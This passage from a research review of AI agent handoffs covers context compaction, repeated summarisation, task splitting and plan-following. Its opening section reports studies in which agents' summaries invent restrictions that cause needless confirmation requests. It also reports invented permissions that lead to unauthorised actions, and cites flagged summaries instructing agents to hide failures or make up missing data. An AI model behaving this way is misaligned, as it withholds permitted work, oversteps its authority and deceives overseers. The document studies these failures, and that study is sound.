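Summaries can also add rules. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, cites OpenAI reports on summaries that its models wrote during training. In one case, a model obeyed restrictions that its predecessor had invented. OpenAI also flagged 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's for containing instructions to hide failures or make up missing data.

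Chu measured how often this happens without an attacker, using small open models on invented office and coding tasks. A ledger specified which actions the agent was allowed to take, so every permission had a correct answer. After compaction, the next session saw only the general instructions and the summary. On new tasks, two AI readers confirmed an unsupported restriction in 1.2% of Qwen3-8B's summaries and an unsupported permission in 0.1%. For gpt-oss-20b, the rates were 2.4% and 1.3%. The true rates may be higher, because the readers checked only summaries that a simple program had flagged.

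Chu tested whether these false sentences changed behaviour by restoring each task to the moment of compaction, replacing the sentences with neutral filler and running the next session again. Replacing false permissions reduced unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. Chu combined these runs only after seeing the results, and the drop was smaller in a later set, from 17 to 11 in 48 runs. When the next session had the full history, it took no unauthorised actions in the first set and 4 in the second. False permissions therefore probably lead some models to act on them, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

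The evidence that false restrictions affect the next session is weaker. In the test Chu planned in advance, the next session asked for unnecessary or mistaken confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original summary and in 119 with the false sentences removed, a difference that could easily be chance. A follow-up found a larger drop, from 121 to 106 of 156 runs, but a third test again found no significant effect. One reason may be that most of these restrictions arose after the agent asked to act on the wrong target and was refused, so removing the false restriction still left the next session without the right target. Stating the true permission, including the target, cut the number of runs with such requests from 126 to 43.

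Many of the invented restrictions seem to have started before the summary. In 46 of 64 cases from the development tasks, the agent's earlier reasoning had already linked the action with approval, often as a guess. Chu replaced a vague sentence in the general instructions, "Some actions need approval," with one saying that only actions named in the rules or the user's request need approval. This reduced the share of summaries with unsupported restrictions from 5.0% to 1.8% on the development tasks, and from 1.8% to 0.3% on new ones. On the new tasks, agents asked for approvals they needed about as often as before, in 2,199 of 3,840 runs compared with 2,205. But the new sentence was true only because these tasks listed every required approval. In a workplace with unwritten rules, it could discourage agents from asking for approval they need.

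### Summaries of summaries

Agents that work for a long time compact their context repeatedly. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that deployed agents carry each summary forward, so the next summary is based on text that has already lost information. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured how much of the damage comes from reusing summaries this way.

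Liu built 56 small text worlds with hidden rules. In one, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps indicate how to set the dials. One button starts a timed operation, and the other completes it only if the settings are right and the agent has made one further move. An agent plays a "life" until it reaches the goal, runs out of moves or breaks a rule that ends the life, and it scores 0 to 5. A world's designer can state all its rules in 300 characters, and every model given such a note averaged at least 4.61.

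Eight lives followed one another in each of four arrangements, with M, F, C and R as the average scores in the last four lives:

- M: one agent plays all the lives and remembers everything.
- F: a new agent plays each life and receives the full record of the earlier ones.
- C: a new agent plays each life from a 300-character note, whose writer could read the full record.
- R: a new agent plays each life from a 300-character note, whose writer saw only the previous note and one life.

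The loss from handing over by notes then has three parts:

M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R)

The terms on the right measure the loss from changing the agent, from summarising once and from summarising repeatedly. The table gives them for three models, each on the ten worlds where it lost most.

| Model | Changing the agent | Summarising once | Summarising repeatedly | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
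| GPT-6 Astra | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 1.31 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 | 2.59 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 2.03 |

Repeated summarising accounts for 82% of the loss for Astra, 70% for Sol and 40% for Terra. Because Liu chose these worlds for their large losses, some of the original scores were probably low by chance, which would exaggerate the gain in a new set of runs. Across all 56 worlds, letting the writer see the full record still recovered 0.39 of Sol's 0.64 loss, or 61%.

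The notes usually preserved earlier conclusions but rarely added new ones. If one of Sol's notes stated a rule correctly, the next note also did 89% of the time, but if a note lacked a rule, the next one supplied it only 14% of the time. Some rules become clear only when an agent compares several lives. An agent that has seen only one life doesn't know which observations will matter later, so it leaves them out of its note. In worlds that Sol could solve within two lives, the loss was almost zero (0.03), because a note only had to state a finished conclusion.

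Better instructions to the writer did not solve this. On Sol's ten worst worlds, the average score was 1.65 with the ordinary notes, 1.98 when the writer was asked to revise the inherited note, and 1.57 when it was asked for a ledger of confirmed, rejected and open ideas. Allowing notes of up to 1,500 characters raised the average to 3.83, probably because the writer could include raw observations as well as conclusions. With a 300-character note from a writer who had the full record, the average was 3.47.

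A saved record can help only if the agent reads it. Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it, but no model's scores improved beyond the margin of error. The agents could already recover most of their progress from their own files, so they had less to gain from the history than in Liu's worlds. Liu also gave the record directly to the writer, whereas Salle and colleagues let the agent decide whether to open the file.

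Liu's remedy may be harder to apply to long projects. Seven lives amount to roughly 45,000 characters, or about 11,000 tokens, given about 33 moves per life and fewer than 200 characters on a typical opening screen. A coding agent can produce hundreds of thousands of tokens, so the writer of each summary would have to read the long input that compaction is meant to avoid.

New agents in Liu's test did very well with the full record of earlier lives, while the stronger model in Ganz and colleagues' test did worse with a weaker model's record than with none. Two differences between the tests may explain this. Liu's earlier agents were the same model as the receiver, and their record contained only screens and actions, whereas Ganz and colleagues also passed on the weaker model's reasoning. Giving Opus or Sol only the commands and their results would test whether that reasoning causes the anchoring.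 If the stronger model still did worse than with no record, the cause would have to be the failed actions themselves or the volume of text.

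## When does splitting a long task among several models pay?

Splitting a long task among several models is worthwhile when one model's accuracy falls steeply as its context fills and the parts of the task are largely independent. With inputs of 128,000 tokens, models from 2024 often did much better when they read the text in pieces, but they did worse when the answer depended on connections between the pieces. Splitting also depends on the models passing each other the necessary information. In 29 of 292 builds in one benchmark, a coding sub-agent never received a detail it needed.

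### Breaking even

Suppose, for illustration, that one model completes a long task 80% of the time. Three models each take a third of the task, with shorter contexts, and each completes its part 96% of the time. With perfect handoffs, all three parts succeed 0.96³, or 88%, of the time. If each of the two handoffs preserves the necessary information with probability q, the whole task succeeds 0.88q² of the time, so q must be at least about 95% to match the single model. The three models succeed 85% of the time if q is 98%, but only 72% if q is 90%.

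Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, turn this trade into a formula. Their task has L steps, all of which must succeed. If ε(c) is the chance that a step fails when the context holds c tokens, they define the risk of that step as

g(c) = −ln(1 − ε(c))

The logarithm turns the multiplication of probabilities into addition, so the risk of a whole task is the sum of the risks of its steps. For a single agent, whose context starts with a task description of c₀ tokens and grows by k tokens per step, the total is

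g(c₀ + k) + g(c₀ + 2k) + … + g(c₀ + Lk)

If a fresh agent takes over after every step with a note of s tokens, its context stays short, but each handoff adds a risk h:

g(c₀ + k) + (L − 1) · [g(c₀ + s + k) + h]

Splitting is better when the second total is smaller. If the risk rises in a straight line, by λ for each extra token, this happens when

L > 2(h + λs) / (λk)

Anchan and Sen give an example with invented values: 400 tokens per step, notes of 300 tokens, λ = 0.000005 and h = 0.02, so about 2% of handoffs lose something essential. With these values, splitting is better for tasks of at least 22 steps. If h is 0.05, the threshold rises to 52 steps. Handing over after every step is usually wasteful. On a long task, the best number of steps per agent is about √(2h / λk), which is between four and five when h = 0.02.

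If accuracy doesn't depend on context length, λ is zero and splitting can only do harm. Anchan and Sen use this to explain why earlier theories disagree. Tran and Kiela argued that a single agent should beat a team that does the same amount of thinking, but their proof assumes that the agent uses its whole context perfectly. Tang and colleagues proved that a team's advantage grows with the length of the task. However, they give the team several independent attempts at every step without counting the extra computation, and the team never hands anything over, so their proof shows the value of repeated attempts and is little evidence about splitting.

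### Testing the formula

In a pilot, Anchan and Sen tested gpt-oss-20b on 100 arithmetic problems placed after different amounts of irrelevant prose. The model gave the wrong number in 5.5% of responses with no prose and 6.0% with about 63,000 tokens of it. But the prompt also asked for a final line in a fixed form, and the share of responses without that line rose from 0% to 25.5%. The number was still right in 47 of those 51 responses.

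Splitting the task would not improve the arithmetic here, so it would help only if format errors count as failures. It could prevent many of those errors, but repeating the instruction next to the question, which Anchan and Sen suggest but do not test, would probably do so with less computation.

Their main experiment compared two whole systems running the same model. Each had to keep a running balance through 20, 50 or 100 transactions of about 400 tokens each. Some transactions reversed an earlier one and identified it only by its number, so the agent had to look up the amount. One system used a single growing conversation. The other started a fresh agent every five transactions and gave it a note listing the balance, any money on hold and the last twelve transactions.

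The single agent's failure rate per step rose from 2.7% when its context held fewer than 2,000 tokens to 71% when it held more than 36,000. The formula gave a break-even point of 10 transactions, based on the failure rates across context lengths and a separate measurement of the handoffs. The table shows the percentage of 100 ledgers completed without a scored error and the percentage with the right final balance.

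| Transactions | Single agent, predicted | Single agent, observed | Split, predicted | Split, observed | Final balance right, single | Final balance right, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46 | 50 | 61 | 69 | 49 | 64 |
| 50 | 1 | 6 | 27 | 24 | 4 | 18 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 11 | 0 | 10 |

The split system outperformed the single agent at every length, and on the longest ledgers it read a tenth as many input tokens. The predictions for the single agent are weak evidence because the failure curve came from the same runs. The predictions for the split system are a better test, and they were within 9 percentage points of the measured results, although Anchan and Sen settled the details of the analysis after all the runs were complete. They also tested no ledgers shorter than the predicted break-even point, below which the single agent should do better.

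The loss from each handoff is the least certain estimate. It was 0.036, meaning that a note kept the necessary information about 96.5% of the time, but the 95% interval ran from −0.10 to 0.18. Even at 96.5%, the 19 handoffs in a ledger of 100 transactions would roughly halve the chance of success. The experimenters also knew in advance that no reversal reached back more than twelve transactions, an advantage that the notes would rarely have in ordinary work.

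Length may not have caused the steep decline either. The same model did arithmetic almost equally well after 63,000 tokens of irrelevant prose. But a ledger is full of similar transactions that can act as distractors, and by the later steps it also contains the agent's own mistakes, which make further mistakes more likely in many models. A fresh agent avoids most of these distractors and mistakes. Replacing the single agent's earlier answers with correct ones would show how much of the benefit of splitting the task comes from removing the mistakes.

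### Cutting up a long document

When the whole input is available from the start, several models can read different pieces at the same time. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, had "workers" each read one piece and a "manager" combine their answers. They express the result as a share of the ideal score:

ρ_system = ρ_task · ρ_manager · ρ_workers

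The first factor is the share that an ideal manager could achieve from perfect notes on each piece. The second is the share that the actual manager keeps when given such notes, and the third is the share that remains after the workers' mistakes. Shorter pieces should reduce these mistakes, but they can't recover information that exists only in the connection between two pieces.

The next table compares reading 128,000 tokens at once with reading them in pieces of 16,000. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except for the open questions and the summaries, where they measure overlap with a reference text on a scale of 0 to 100.

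| Task | GPT-4o mini, whole | GPT-4o mini, pieces | Llama-3.1-70B, whole | Llama-3.1-70B, pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the value for a key | 60 | 100 | 15 | 100 |
| Find the Kth largest or smallest number | 11 | 50 | 9 | 57 |
| Open questions | 23 | 37 | 56 | 63 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 31 | 44 | 23 | 26 |
| Summarise | 13 | 15 | 19 | 24 |
| Name a masked speaker in a script | 19 | 15 | 18 | 7 |

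Splitting helped on every task except the last, where a worker has to recognise a character from relationships that may appear anywhere in the script. There, Llama's score fell from 17 with pieces of 64,000 tokens to 4 with pieces of 1,000. On the number task, GPT-4o mini with the list split into pieces beat the stronger GPT-4o, which scored 33 when it read the whole list.

These models date from 2024. Leading models now find single facts almost perfectly in much longer inputs, so the first row would look different today. The number task is more relevant to current models because it requires comparing many items, which they still do badly.

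The number task also shows why a worker's instructions often have to differ from the original question. When the task is to find the second-smallest number in a list, each worker must return the two smallest numbers in its piece. A worker that returned only its second-smallest number would miss the answer if the answer was the smallest number in its piece. Xu and colleagues had a "planner" model rewrite the instructions, which worked better than passing on the original question. They also found that trying each piece size on five documents was enough to choose one that scored within 4 points of the best.

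### Letting the model decide how to split

A recursive language model splits the task itself. In *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025), the input stays outside the context as a variable in a Python program, and the main model receives only the input's length and a short sample. It writes code to search the text or cut it up, and the code can send pieces to other model calls and store their answers. A loop of a few lines can therefore start thousands of calls without adding their text to the main model's context. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a related design in which the model opens a new context for each subproblem, reads only that context while working on it, and returns only the answer.

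Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5 as the main model and the cheaper GPT-5-mini for the other calls. The "code only" version could search and process the text but not call another model, which separates the benefit of keeping text out of the context from the benefit of delegating. The scores are percentages.

| Test and input length in tokens | Whole input in context | Code only | Code and one level of calls | Code and three levels of calls |
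|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about code, 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus, 6 to 11 million | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| OOLONG, 131,000 | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs, 32,000 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

The first two rows are weak evidence about overload, because many or all of the inputs exceeded GPT-5's 272,000-token context window. But they show that delegating adds little when the model only needs to locate a few relevant passages, since code alone produced nearly the whole gain.

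Delegation mattered more on OOLONG, where the model has to judge the meaning of almost every line. Without other models to call, the code had to rely on crude methods such as keyword matching, and GPT-5 did worse than when it read the whole input. But the gain from 44% to 56% with delegation is only 6 of 50 questions. The gain was much larger on OOLONG-Pairs, but its 20 questions require long lists of matching pairs, so part of that gain may come from letting a program assemble the answer.

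Adding levels of delegation can make results worse. When Zhang and colleagues increased the levels from one to three with Qwen3-Coder-480B, its score fell on three of the four tests, including from 48% to 32% on OOLONG. The model often wrote code with syntax errors, and each extra level gave it more chances to do so.

A model may also choose a poor way to split the work. On LongCoT-mini, a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 by itself scored 26.0% in maths, but only 5.6% as a recursive model. With hints about how to divide the problems, it scored 32.0%. In computer science the three scores were 40.4%, 11.0% and 46.0%. Scores in logic and chess improved greatly even without hints, but running code may account for much of that gain.

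An audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues, which Anchan and Sen cite, found a similar gap between splits designed by experts and those designed by software. On a task that combined investors' transactions with long price tables, an expert's split raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5 for about 16% more money. Six automated systems gained at most 6.6 points at two to five times the cost. The expert's split raised GPT-4o's score only from 22.1 to 22.6, which fits the formula, because shorter contexts can't help much if a model fails most of the steps even then.

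### Details that never reach the sub-agent

In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) measured what a delegation message can leave out. They asked seven models to build AI agents for simulated businesses. An orchestrator interviewed the customer, then delegated the coding to a sub-agent, which was the same model in a new conversation. The sub-agent saw only what the orchestrator wrote to it.

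Most omissions are hard to count, so the researchers looked for one exact detail. The finished program would receive documents in a field called "file_data", and its code had to use that name. In 29 of 292 builds, the orchestrator had the name but never passed it on. All 29 were among the 126 builds for tasks with attached documents, so the omission rate was 23% where the detail mattered.

In one case, Claude Opus 4.8 was building a program to review contracts. The orchestrator told the sub-agent that the document text was "whatever is in the input". The sub-agent guessed three field names, all wrong, so the finished program never read a contract. It still scored 0.37 out of 1, so such a failure can easily go unnoticed.

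The omission was more common in weaker models. It occurred in 8 of 18 relevant builds by GPT-OSS-120B, 4 of 18 by Opus 4.8, 4 of 18 by GPT-5.5, and none by Claude Opus 5 or Kimi K3. On contract review, builds with the omission averaged 0.18 and the others 0.44, but part of this gap is probably because the weaker models did worse work in general. The field name was never missing when Opus 5, Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 worked in its developer's own coding software, where the agent that wrote the code could read the specification itself.

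Splitting the work did not always lower the final score. Without instructions to test and improve its work, Opus 5 scored 55.7 with the orchestrator and 51.7 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding software. With those instructions, it scored 44.7 with the orchestrator and 59.1 in Claude Code. Each score is based on only three builds per task, so a single broken build can change it considerably.

Srivastava and colleagues plan to give the sub-agent the specification as a file. The orchestrator then does not have to predict which details matter, and the file adds few tokens to the sub-agent's context. The orchestrator would still have to copy out any requirements that exist only in its conversation with the customer.

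### Plans that the executor does not follow

A plan is another kind of handoff, and the model that receives it may not follow it. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three open models write a plan and then carry it out one action at a time, with the plan in the context. A program checked whether all the steps it could match to actions happened in the planned order. In most combinations of model and benchmark, they did in only 12% to 45% of runs. The exception was WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, where they did in 42% to 68% of runs.

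Qwen3.6-35B followed longer plans less often. On Mind2Web, another web benchmark, it kept to 31.5% of plans with four or five steps, 17.9% of those with six or seven, and 8.6% of those with eight to ten. This decline could occur without overload. If the model had the same chance of following each step, about 77%, the rates for the two longer groups would be roughly 19% and 10%. On ALFWorld, which has household tasks described in text, the rate fell from 36.5% for plans with four or five steps to 9.5% for those with six or seven, while a constant chance per step would give about 23% for the longer plans. Something else must contribute there, but it may be only that longer plans belong to harder tasks.

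The measure is also rough. The program agreed weakly with two human raters (kappa of 0.31 and 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement), though the raters agreed with each other only slightly more (0.35). And departing from a plan can be sensible if the plan turns out to be wrong.

The next table gives DeepSeek-V4's success rate in percent under four arrangements, which helps show whether keeping to the plan matters. In the third, software made the model follow a fixed plan. In the fourth, an orchestrator divided the task into subgoals and gave each to a worker.

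| Benchmark | No plan | Own plan in the context | Fixed plan enforced | Orchestrator and workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44.0 | 48.0 | 55.6 | 84.0 |
| Mind2Web | 5.8 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38.4 | 36.0 | 37.2 | 44.2 |
| WebArena | 45.5 | 47.2 | 37.2 | 53.7 |

Putting a plan in the context raised or lowered success by no more than 4 points. Enforcing a fixed plan helped on ALFWorld but hurt on WebArena, where a page may not match the plan. Dividing the task among several workers did best on three of the four benchmarks. The fixed plan did much worse on the same tasks, so the advantage probably comes from how the orchestrator divides and coordinates the work, not just from making the model follow a plan.

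In these tests, the same model wrote and followed the plan. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) also tested plans from stronger models. On SWE-bench Verified, the model doing the work received only the problem, wrote its own plan first, or received a plan from a stronger model such as Claude Opus 4.5. All three conditions used the same coding software and the same limit of 100 turns for carrying out the work.

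In a preliminary check, two open models of about 30 billion parameters raised their success rates by 1.8 to 2.4 points when they wrote their own plans. That gain could come from the extra planning turn as much as from the plan. Thangarajah and colleagues report that changing only the source of the plan had a larger effect, and that the gains exceeded the losses they saw when models moved to unfamiliar coding software. This agrees with the finding that a weaker model benefits from a stronger model's record of unfinished work. A good plan could help even a model that ignores the order of the steps, for example by naming the right file to edit. Giving the model the same facts as an unordered list would show how much the plan's structure adds.
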